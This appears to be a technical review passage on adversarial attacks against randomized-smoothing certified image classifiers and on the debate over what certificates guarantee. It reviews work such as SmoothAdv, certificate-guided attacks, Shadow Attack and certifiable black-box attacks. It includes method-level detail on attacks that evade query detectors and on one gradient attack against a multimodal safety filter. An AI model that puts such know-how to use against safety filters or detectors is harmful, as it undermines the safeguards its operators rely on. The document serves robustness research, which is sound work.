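Cohen and colleagues used the version with noise to test how tight their certificates are in practice. They took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed it with σ = 0.25, and attacked the photographs that the smoothed classifier classified correctly and certified. The attack took 20 steps and used 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph at each step. It found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius R for 17% of the photographs and within 2R for 53%.

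For just over half of the photographs, the certificate therefore covers more than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so no valid certificate could more than double the radius, even if it used more information about the network. The other 47% may have larger safe distances, or the attack may have missed closer examples. Its 20 steps of length 0.1 add up to 2.0, while 2R can be as large as 1.95 at this noise level, so for the photographs with the largest radii the attack had to move in an almost straight line to reach 2R.

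### Two attacks on similar classifiers

The label-only attacks of Maho and colleagues stopped at distortions at least 30 times the certified radius. One of their classifiers, like the one in Cohen and colleagues' test, was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images with a σ of 0.25. For a photograph with a certified radius of 0.5, 30 times that is a distortion of 15, whereas the gradient attack had about an even chance of finding an adversarial example within 1.0.

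The comparison isn't exact, because Maho and colleagues used different photographs, averaged distortions over all of them, and used a voting rule that never abstained. Their two classifiers with less noise have no comparable result in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. But for the classifier similar to Cohen and colleagues', these differences are too small to explain a factor of 15 between the two results, so most of the gap must come from the label-only attacks.

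Computing power doesn't explain the difference either. The gradient attack computed 20,000 gradients per photograph, which takes about as long as 60,000 ordinary runs of the network. A label-only attack that sends 2,000 queries to a classifier that takes 100 votes per query makes the defender run the network 200,000 times, but the attacker learns only one class from each query.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* cites experiments by Maho and colleagues as evidence of a notable gap between certified and observed robustness. It proposes larger certificates for base classifiers whose output provably changes slowly with the input. This kind of knowledge about the base classifier can enlarge a certified radius, but Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that for many photographs the possible gain is less than a factor of two.

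### Choosing the right average

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their attack didn't maximise quite the right quantity. If *F* is the network's score for the correct class, on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack maximised the average loss of the individual noisy copies:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log F(x'+\varepsilon_i).$$

Salman and colleagues averaged the scores first and then took the logarithm:

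$$-\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}F(x'+\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The order matters because the logarithm becomes very large in magnitude for scores near zero. Suppose one noisy copy of the fire engine has a score of 0.9 for "fire engine" and another has 0.001. The network already misclassifies the second copy, so lowering its score to 0.0001 gains no votes, but it raises the first objective by 1.15. Halving the score of the first copy is more useful, but raises that objective by only 0.35. The second objective rises by only 0.001 for the change to the second copy and by 0.69 for the change to the first. The first attack therefore spends much of its effort on copies that the network already misclassifies.

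Salman and colleagues called their attack SmoothAdv and tested it on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers. With a single noisy copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary PGD attack on the base classifier *f*. Adding copies strengthened the attack and narrowed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, but they saw no noticeable gain beyond 128 copies.

Accuracy under this attack rose when the defender's PREDICT procedure used more votes, because PREDICT abstained less often and abstentions count as errors. In contrast, Maho and colleagues found that label-only attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer votes. A gradient attacker computes the perturbation from the network, so unreliable votes don't disrupt the search.

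### The same search without gradients

Salman and colleagues also tried a version that needs no gradients. A result known as Stein's lemma gives the slope of the average score from the scores alone:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,F(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The attacker multiplies each noise vector by the score of the copy it produced and averages the results. This is a sampling attack whose search noise *s* equals σ, and it works even if *f* returns only a class. In their tests it was "quite weak", and they suspected this was because its estimates varied too much from one sample to the next.

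A rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has an average score of 0.9 and the steepest slope that the smoothing theorem allows there. With 128 noisy copies, the angle between the estimated and true gradients is at least about 88 degrees (a cosine of at most about 0.04). Most of the error arises because every noise vector gets a weight near 0.9, whether or not it points in a useful direction.

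The NES attack avoids that error by comparing scores in opposite directions. If the score were nearly linear over that distance, 64 such pairs would give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.14 to the true gradient. The poor result therefore shows the weakness of one simple estimator, and a better sampling attack could come closer to the gradient attack.

### Training on the attack

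Salman and colleagues also used their attack to train better base classifiers. At each training step, they attacked the smoothed version of the current network, added Gaussian noise to the resulting adversarial examples, and trained the network to classify these noisy copies correctly. They then certified the finished classifier with the same CERTIFY procedure. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best model for each radius.

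| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (%) | Training on SmoothAdv (%) | With pre-training on ImageNet as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Salman and colleagues chose the best of several hundred CIFAR-10 models for each radius, which slightly inflates the results. With 10,000 test images, this selection could explain a point or two of a 15-point gain.

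The attack provides no guarantee itself, but training against it improves certificates because the network learns to classify noisy copies more consistently, which raises the top-class probability p_A. Ordinary adversarial training of *f* helped noticeably less, since it doesn't prepare the network for noise. Training against the attack sometimes lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and using larger perturbations raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones.

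On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from sampling error, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the comparison proves that the new classifiers are more robust at the distances compared. Attack results alone couldn't prove this.

### Using the certificate to guide the attack

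A certificate also shows an attacker where not to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses this information in two stages.

The attacker first follows the gradient that narrows the gap between the two most likely classes under noise. At each point the attacker computes the certified radius and takes a longer step, since a shorter one can't change the prediction. For the fire engine, the first step must be longer than 0.58. Later steps must also end outside the certified balls around all earlier points, and a binary search finds the shortest step that does so. Fixed limits keep the steps from becoming too short or too long.

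The second stage begins when the prediction changes, say to "toaster". The new photograph has its own certified radius, within which *g* still returns "toaster", so the attacker can move back towards the original by slightly less than that radius and keep the wrong prediction. If the photograph is 1.4 from the original and has a radius of 0.3, the attacker can move to about 1.1, compute a new radius there, and repeat. The attack follows one line towards the original and keeps to one wrong class, so it may miss a closer adversarial example in another direction.

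Cullen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the final image had a certificate for the wrong class, so images on which the classifier would abstain did not count. They compared their attack with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older gradient method that searches for small perturbations. They ran all three against the smoothed classifier. The results below are for a ResNet-18 with σ = 0.5.

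| Data set | Attack | Success (%) | Median distortion | Distortion divided by certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91 | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 98 | 3.13 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63 | 1.14 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82 | 2.05 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 53 | 33.22 | 48 |

The new attack was also faster, taking 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph to PGD's 51. On CIFAR-10 its distortions were 10% smaller than PGD's at almost the same success rate. The ImageNet medians are harder to compare because they include only successful attacks, and PGD succeeded on many more photographs, some of which were probably harder to attack. Dividing the distortion by the certified radius partly corrects for this and leaves the new attack with a smaller advantage.

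Against the same smoothed ImageNet classifier, one gradient attack produced a distortion of 2.3 times the certified radius, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produced one of 48 times. The Carlini–Wagner gap is larger than the one Maho and colleagues found with label-only attacks, so access to gradients doesn't guarantee a small distortion.

### Should a system publish its certificates?

Cullen and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't break any certificate, but they conclude that publishing certificates can make a system less secure. They recommend keeping both the certificates and the class probabilities secret. Hiding the radius alone wouldn't help, because anyone who has the class probabilities and σ can calculate it. Their attack kept its advantage over the other attacks even with only an approximate value of σ.

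Cullen and colleagues' experiments provide limited support for this advice. They assumed that the attacker could compute gradients through the network and through the vote. An attacker who has the network's weights can run CERTIFY themselves, so keeping the certificate secret would make no difference. The advice matters for an attacker who can only query the system and would have to estimate gradients or take them from a substitute network. The paper mentions both options but doesn't test them, so how much a published certificate helps a black-box attacker remains unmeasured.

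### Certificates for the wrong class

The attacks above look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, wanted a misclassified image with a large certified radius of its own. Such an image has to lie deep inside the region of the wrong class, so they allowed perturbations with a large ℓ2 norm but tried to make them inconspicuous. Their Shadow Attack chooses a wrong class *ȳ* and maximises

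$$-L(x+\delta,\bar y)-\lambda_c C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}TV(\delta)-\lambda_s D(\delta).$$

*L* is the loss for the wrong class *ȳ*, averaged over 400 noisy copies, so a low value means that the classifier assigns nearly all the copies to *ȳ*. The other terms are penalties. *C* limits the average change in each colour channel, *TV* limits differences between neighbouring pixels, and *D* limits differences between the red, green and blue changes. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas.

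Such a change can be hard to notice, but lightening a whole ImageNet photograph by two brightness levels moves it by 3.0, five times the fire engine's certified radius.

The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. A version restricted to grey changes succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radii of the original and the attacked images.

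| Data set | σ | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues describe attacked images as having larger radii on average than the originals, but on ImageNet this holds only at σ = 0.25. At the two higher noise levels, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii, perhaps because the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes. A small radius could therefore suggest an attack at those levels, but the radii of attacked and original images overlap too much for a reliable test. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv training raised the average radius of the original images to 0.60, but attacked images still had a larger average radius of 0.65.

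The attack also worked on networks with deterministic certificates from interval bounds. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness levels, about 33% of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong class, while about 28% of the original images received one for the right class.

None of this contradicts the smoothing theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. The original image lies outside the attacked image's certified radius. The certified balls of two images with different predictions can't overlap, so the images must be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. An attacker who wants a larger false certificate therefore has to hide a larger change to the image. In one of Ghiasi and colleagues' examples, the original photograph has a radius of 0.13 and the attacked one 0.24, so the attack must have moved the image by at least 0.37.

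### The argument over certification and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main point is that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Researchers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that is accurate only if the received input is clean and the prediction is correct, and a deployed system can't check either condition. As an extreme example, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input would be useless, yet every input would be certified at a radius of 0.67σ.

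They conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with an input, and that only its absence is a reliable signal. They also note that certificates rarely cover rotations and other geometric changes, and that a user can't judge what a radius of 2 means without knowing how far apart the images in a data set are. They argue that calling such results guarantees may produce "security theater", in which users feel safe and neglect other protections. They cite this false confidence in answer to the objection that partial protection is better than none. But they offer no evidence of how users of certified systems behave, and list that question for future research.

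*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) is the best defence of certification. It separates two uses of certificates, the first of which is measuring a model before deployment. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a useless constant classifier would score badly. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack for the whole population of inputs, as it is for a test set. The proof assumes that perturbations within the radius never change the true class, and that inputs from different classes are at least twice the radius apart.

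Certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of certified accuracy across the population. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that the population figure is at least about 43.5% with 95% confidence, not counting CERTIFY's small failure probability.

The second use is to check each input after deployment. If a system answers only when the certified radius is larger than the attacker's limit, any answer it gives is the one the original photograph would have received. That answer may be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the mistake. Here a certificate does provide information about tampering, contrary to the broadest version of the claim in *Position*. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker respects the limit. The disagreement is over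 whether attackers will respect it, and the Shadow Attack does not.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small ℓp changes is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails on changes nobody can see isn't safe against larger ones. They doubt that anyone can define visual similarity precisely enough to certify it, and if a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Some other changes can be certified, such as rotations, for which the limit applies to the angle instead of the pixels. These arguments justify certifying small distances, but a user who treats the certificate as proof that an image is genuine can still be fooled.

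The two groups also disagree about whether randomized smoothing is fast enough to check every input. Mangal and colleagues consider it too slow and prefer Lipschitz networks, while Cullen and colleagues point out that the defender can spread the noisy copies over many processors. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card, while a prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. A service that only makes predictions can still rely on the certified accuracy from its tests, but it has no certified radius for the photograph it is classifying.

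## Attacks that come with their own probability guarantee

NATTACK learns a distribution that yields many adversarial examples, but it gives no guarantee of how many of its samples will succeed. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the mathematics of randomized smoothing to prove that a model will misclassify at least a stated share of the samples from an attack distribution, including samples that the attacker has never submitted.

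### The smoothing theorem with the roles reversed

A defender wants *f* to return "fire engine" on nearly all noisy copies of a photograph. The attacker wants another photograph, *x'*, whose noisy copies nearly all get some other class. With search noise *s*, correct class *y* and a target share *p*, the condition is

$$\Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I)}\big[f(x'+\varepsilon)\ne y\big]\ge p.$$

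The attack is label-only. To check the condition, the attacker submits noisy copies of *x'*, counts the wrong labels and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, p_adv, on the true share of wrong labels, much as CERTIFY does for correct ones. If p_adv is at least *p*, the attacker has a guarantee with a failure probability of 0.001. Most of the experiments that compare the attack with earlier ones use 50 copies and a *p* of only 10%, which requires at least 14 wrong labels. A guarantee of 90% would require at least 66 copies, all misclassified, and the experiments at that level use 500 or 1,000.

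The condition does not limit the distance between *x'* and the original. An attacker could centre the distribution on an ordinary photograph of a toaster and get a valid but useless guarantee. The attack's usefulness therefore depends on how small that distance can be.

The theorem helps to bring it closer. It treats all wrong classes as one class and applies the Neyman–Pearson argument to them, which limits how fast their share of the labels can fall as the distribution moves. For Gaussian noise, the share stays at or above *p* for every shift δ with

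$$\|\delta\|\le s\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_{adv})-\Phi^{-1}(p)\right].$$

If *s* is 0.25, p_adv is 0.97 and *p* is 0.9, the attacker can move the distribution by 0.25 × (1.88 − 1.28), or 0.15, without further queries. When *p* = 0.5, the expression is the usual formula for a certified radius. The theorem also covers other continuous noise, such as Laplace or Cauchy, but the attacker then has to estimate the permitted shift by simulation. Since *f* may be a random function, any noise that the defender adds counts as part of *f*.

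### How the search works

Hong and colleagues find a first distribution in two ways. One method uses a separate network, trained on ImageNet, as a substitute for the target. The attacker changes the photograph to make the substitute's internal features for its noisy copies differ as much as possible from those for the original, and allows larger and larger changes until the target misclassifies enough copies. The other method draws random images until the target misclassifies enough noisy copies of one, then uses binary search along the line from that image back to the original.

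The attacker next shifts the distribution towards the original photograph by the distance the theorem allows, tests a fresh batch of noisy copies and repeats. If some copies still get the correct label, the attacker tilts the shift to run alongside the decision boundary. If the allowed shift is longer than the remaining distance, the attack returns the original photograph as the distribution's centre, because noise alone is then enough to fool the model.

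These shifts are small when the noise is small. With 50 copies, p_adv can't exceed 0.87 even if every copy is misclassified. The main comparisons used *s* = 0.025 and *p* = 10%, so one shift covers at most 0.06. On ImageNet, the version with a substitute network used about 150 queries per photograph, or three batches, so it could make almost no shifts, and nearly all of its success there must come from the substitute.

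Testing several distributions and keeping one that passes raises the failure probability, just as repeated runs of CERTIFY do, to as much as 1.2% over 12 batches. Testing only the chosen distribution on a final batch would fix this.

### Results against defences that add noise

Hong and colleagues compared their attack with 16 earlier black-box attacks. One defence added Gaussian noise of 0.02 to each input, as Qin and colleagues did in their experiments. Another added noise of 0.2 to the scores from which the model computes its answer. The table gives average success rates across several networks on CIFAR-10 and for one network on ImageNet.

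| Defence and type of earlier attack | Data set | Earlier attacks, no defence (%) | Earlier attacks, with defence (%) | Attack with a guarantee, with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, all attacks | CIFAR-10 | 92 | 30 | 93 |
| Input noise, all attacks | ImageNet | 69 | 25 | 99 |
| Output noise, label-only | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 41 | 93 |
| Output noise, label-only | ImageNet | 60 | 24 | 99 |
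| Output noise, score-based | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 91 | 93 |
| Output noise, score-based | ImageNet | 72 | 62 | 99 |

The defender's input noise slightly helped the attack, reducing its average distortion by 4.2% and its queries by 2.1%. This noise adds to the attack's search noise, so a search noise of 0.025 reaches the network as noise of about 0.032, and more noise makes the network easier to fool. The attack also bases every decision on a count over a whole batch of answers. The earlier attacks lacked this averaging and would probably have done better with it.

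The averages also mix attacks with different aims. Some of the earlier attacks changed the image by less than 0.5 on average, and input noise easily stopped them. Others changed it far more, with mixed results. On ImageNet with input noise, RayS left the model 47.9% accurate at an average distortion of 28, while an ℓ∞ version of Bandit cut its accuracy from 67% to 6.7% with ten queries at a distortion of 25. The attack with a guarantee cut accuracy to 1.7% at a distortion of 14 with the substitute network, and to zero at a distortion of 32 without it. The 1.7% result is strong, but the substitute was trained on the same photographs as the target. The earlier attacks also had a distance limit, while the new one only tried to keep the distance small.

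"Success" here means that the attacker kept drawing samples until the model got one wrong. The guarantee is that one sample in ten will work. As with NATTACK, some successes against a randomised model may be one-off errors.

Hong and colleagues also report that a system designed to detect attack queries never flagged their attack, although it flagged the earlier attacks nearly every time.

### Results against adversarial training

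Hong and colleagues write that the attack can reach a 100% success rate against networks trained on adversarial examples, but with a larger perturbation. It reached that rate on one of the two CIFAR-10 networks they tested. The table also includes a label-only attack from the earlier work for comparison.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy left (%) | Average distortion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
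| ℓ∞-trained, 80.9% accurate | With substitute network | 21.2 | 4.29 | 548 |
| ℓ∞-trained | With random start | 9.8 | 6.31 | 412 |
| ℓ∞-trained | RayS | 7.3 | 4.29 | 721 |
| ℓ2-trained, 59.2% accurate | With substitute network | 20.4 | 6.06 | 809 |
| ℓ2-trained | With random start | 0.0 | 8.18 | 461 |
| ℓ2-trained | HopSkipJump | 5.1 | 3.53 | 1,332 |

RayS beat both versions of the new attack on the first network, and its distortion was no larger than either's. On the second network, HopSkipJump came close to the best version of the new attack with less than half the distortion but almost three times as many queries. Against adversarial training, the new attack's main advantage was needing fewer queries than most earlier attacks.

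### The effect of noise and of the target share

The mean distance of an attack distribution is the distance from the original to the centre *x'*, while the distortion of a sample also includes the random noise around that centre. When the noise level changes, one of these distances increases and the other decreases. The figures below are for *p* = 90%.

| Search noise *s* | CIFAR-10, mean distance | CIFAR-10, distortion of a sample | ImageNet, mean distance | ImageNet, distortion of a sample |
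|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.96 | 7.39 | 16.78 | 41.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.34 | 12.95 | 16.78 | 87.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 19.41 | 2.27 | 135.47 |

As the noise increases, the centre of the distribution gets closer to the original image, while the samples get further from it. At *s* = 0.5, the centre of a typical CIFAR-10 distribution is nearly the original image, but each sample is an extremely grainy version of it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a wider distribution covers more of the surrounding space, so it includes more misclassified points without having to move.

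Raising *p* has a smaller effect. At *s* = 0.25, raising it from 50% to 95% increased the mean distance from 1.63 to 2.65 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.89 to 19.98 on ImageNet. The distortion of a sample barely changed, since most of it is noise. The theorem guarantees that a distribution at 95% can move by 0.41 before it drops to 50%. The mean distances at the two settings differed by 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, so the share of wrong labels seems to change far more slowly along these attacks' paths than in the worst case.

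An attacker can also run a diffusion model over the samples to remove the noise. The guarantee still holds, because the denoiser can count as part of the model under attack. At *s* = 0.25, this reduced the distortion of a CIFAR-10 sample from 12.95 to 9.04 but raised the mean distance from 2.34 to 10.38. The denoiser removes the noise that was causing most of the errors, so the centre of the distribution has to be farther from the original image to cause them.

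### How close the two guarantees can come

Suppose the defender has a certificate at the original image *x*, the attacker has a guarantee at *x'*, and both use Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ on the same *f*. The following derivation, which is not a published result, gives the smallest possible distance between *x* and *x'*.

The defender knows that *f* returns the correct class on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of *x*. The attacker knows that it does so on at most 1 − *p* of the noisy copies of *x'*. The smoothing theorem connects the two. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, it limits how far a class's probability can rise as well as how far it can fall, whatever the network. By its Lipschitz form, the correct class can fall from p_A to 1 − *p* only if the distance satisfies

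$$\frac{\|x'-x\|}{\sigma}\ge\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p).$$

Since Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) equals −Φ⁻¹(*p*), this becomes

$$\|x'-x\|\ge\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)+\Phi^{-1}(p)\right).$$

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and *p* = 0.9, the smallest possible distance between *x* and *x'* is 0.25 × (2.33 + 1.28), or about 0.90. This is the sum of two radii. The correct class gets more than half the votes at every point within 0.58 of *x* and less than half at every point within 0.32 of *x'*, so the two balls can touch but can't overlap. The bound is exact when *f* is linear.

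| Guaranteed share *p* of misclassified samples | Least distance of the centre from *x* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 1.16 |

A distribution with a modest guarantee can thus have its centre inside the certified ball, and both its guarantee and the certificate still hold. At *p* = 10% and a distance of 0.26, *f* classifies up to 90% of the samples correctly, and the vote still returns the correct class. At *p* = 1%, the centre can be the clean photograph itself, because a p_A of 0.99 already allows *f* to misclassify one noisy copy in a hundred.

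Even a high *p* doesn't prove that the smoothed classifier *g* has changed its prediction at *x'*. If "fire engine" keeps 10% of the votes and the other 90% are spread thinly over 999 classes, "fire engine" still wins. To show that *g* is wrong there, the attacker would have to bound the share of one particular wrong class.

The formula applies only when the attacker and the defender use the same noise level. An attacker who queries *f* directly with *s* = 0.025 faces no minimum distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker's samples lie about 1.4 from their centre, while the defender's noisy copies lie about 13.9 from theirs, so p_A gives almost no information about how *f* labels the attacker's samples.

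The same attacker is limited again if it has to query the vote. In the earlier worked example, with *s* = 0.025, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the typical vote around the clean image was 16.1 standard deviations away from the point where *g* could change. The share of samples that change *g* has the same kind of bound as before, with *s* in place of σ. For this share to reach 90%, the centre must move by at least 0.025 × (16.1 + 1.28), or about 0.43.

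### Why some distributions sit almost on the original

In one of Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, with *s* = 0.25 and *p* = 90%, the version with a random start ended at an average mean distance of 0.27, well below 0.90. Their main experiment with the same noise and target share gave 2.34. By the formula, a centre can be 0.27 away only if the correct class gets at most 42% of the noisy copies of the original image. For the distance of 0.43 at *s* = 0.5, the limit is 34%. The networks were already failing on noisy copies of the clean image, so the attack needed to move the centre only a short distance.

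These networks were trained on ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimensions Gaussian noise puts almost no probability near the clean image, so the distributions of natural images and images with moderately strong noise hardly overlap. There is no particular reason to expect these networks to label the noisy images correctly. Smoothing such a network would give no useful certificate at this noise level. A short mean distance therefore mostly measures how poorly the network classifies noisy images, and is not evidence against certificates.

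A defender can reverse the effect by making the model robust to noise. Hong and colleagues put a denoising network in front of the classifier and trained it on the attacker's noise level of 0.25. The mean distance rose to 10.21, though the attack still achieved its 90% guarantee for 88% of the images.

### A noise-trained network without the vote

The paper's appendix has a section on attacking randomized smoothing, but it doesn't include a test on a certified smoothed classifier. Hong and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, as one does before smoothing, and attacked it directly with *s* = 0.25 and *p* = 90%. They didn't take a vote over noisy copies of the input or compute any certificates.

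| Noise in training | Mean distance | Batches of queries | Images with a guaranteed attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 14 | 91.2 |
| 0.12 | 6.72 | 24 | 88.4 |
| 0.25 | 11.84 | 34 | 87.2 |
| 0.50 | 10.12 | 30 | 90.6 |

Training on the attacker's noise level multiplied the mean distance by five and more than doubled the number of batches. This fits the formula, in which the required distance grows with p_A. But the mean distance of 11.84 is 13 times the formula's minimum for an image with p_A = 0.99, so either the network is much more robust than the worst case or the search stopped far from the nearest solution, as happens with other label-only attacks. Changing every colour value in the image by about 54 brightness levels gives a distance of 11.84.

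Hong and colleagues conclude from the 87.2% that the certified accuracy of smoothing with σ = 0.25 can be at most 12.8%. This is a mistake, because certified accuracy always refers to a radius and they name none. With 100,000 noisy copies, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95 at this noise level, so certified accuracy at a distance of 11.84 is zero with or without an attack. At a radius of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 61% certified accuracy, and an attack distribution centred 11.84 away doesn't lower that figure.

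*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a safety filter for combinations of text and images, and it includes a more direct test. The attack used gradients to raise the probability that the filter answers "Safe" under noise, which is the quantity the certificate bounds. It added text to the end of the prompt and changed the image within an ℓ2 limit. The attack didn't violate the certificate, but it ran on only 20 examples. Because 20 trials without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence, the theorem is much better evidence than the experiment.

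### Regions where every image is misclassified

A guarantee of 90% leaves open where the other 10% lie. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, aim for regions with no exceptions. Their method, PARADE, needs the network's weights. For changes in pixel brightness it works as follows:

1. Run ordinary attacks thousands of times on one image and fit a box around the adversarial examples they find. The box gives each colour value its own range.
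2. Ask a verifier based on convex relaxation to prove that the network returns the same wrong class throughout the box. If the proof fails, the verifier still returns a linear lower bound on the gap between the wrong class's score and its nearest rival's.
3. Use this bound to shrink the box where it does the most good, keeping the sum of the ranges as large as possible, and try the proof again.

The method found a region containing more than 1,000 images in 193 of 194 cases, while a simpler method that shrinks all ranges equally did so in 141. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, a typical region held about 10⁵⁷³ images and took around two minutes to find. Even narrow ranges can produce a number this large. If about 1,900 of an image's 3,072 colour values can each take two neighbouring brightness levels, that already makes 10⁵⁷³ combinations.

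Dimitrov and colleagues also show that a high average success rate can hide areas where an attack often fails. They used an earlier method to build 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits in which random samples fooled the network 95.5% of the time on average. Then they sampled only the corner of each region nearest to the original image, with sides a tenth of the region's width in each dimension. The success rate in that corner was below 50% in 14 of the 24 regions and zero in nine. Similarly, an attack distribution with a 90% guarantee could have most of its successes farther from the original image, so an attacker who picks out the samples closest to the original can't count on the 90%.

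Guarantees that hold with certainty are limited to smaller networks. The largest network in these tests had about 62,000 units, and Dimitrov and colleagues say ImageNet is out of reach for the verifiers their method depends on. The attack by Hong and colleagues needs only predicted labels and works on a network of any size.

To measure how well these examples work against smoothing, Dimitrov and colleagues took the centre of each box, moved it back within a permitted distance of the original if necessary, and ran CERTIFY on it. They used the radius that CERTIFY returned for the wrong class as the strength of the attack. Hong and colleagues use a similar measure on a different scale. If all the wrong labels belong to one class, a guaranteed share *p* under noise σ corresponds to a radius of σΦ⁻¹(*p*), so 90% at σ = 0.25 corresponds to a radius of 0.32.

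The radii at the box centres were two to six times the average radius for individual attacks. They were also larger than the 95th percentile for individual attacks, which was 37% to 61% of the radius at the box centre, depending on the network. These results don't invalidate the certificate at the original image. The experiment excluded images whose permitted distance was more than 1.33 times the certified radius R. Since the two certified balls can't overlap, the wrong class's radius could be at most a third of R.

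The comparison favours the boxes in two ways. Dimitrov and colleagues chose the smoothing noise that gave their own examples the largest radii, then also used it for the other attacks. The individual attacks were also aimed at *f*, so they are weak against *g*. The comparison didn't include a gradient attack on *g* itself, such as the one Cohen and colleagues used against their own classifier, which would have been a harder test.
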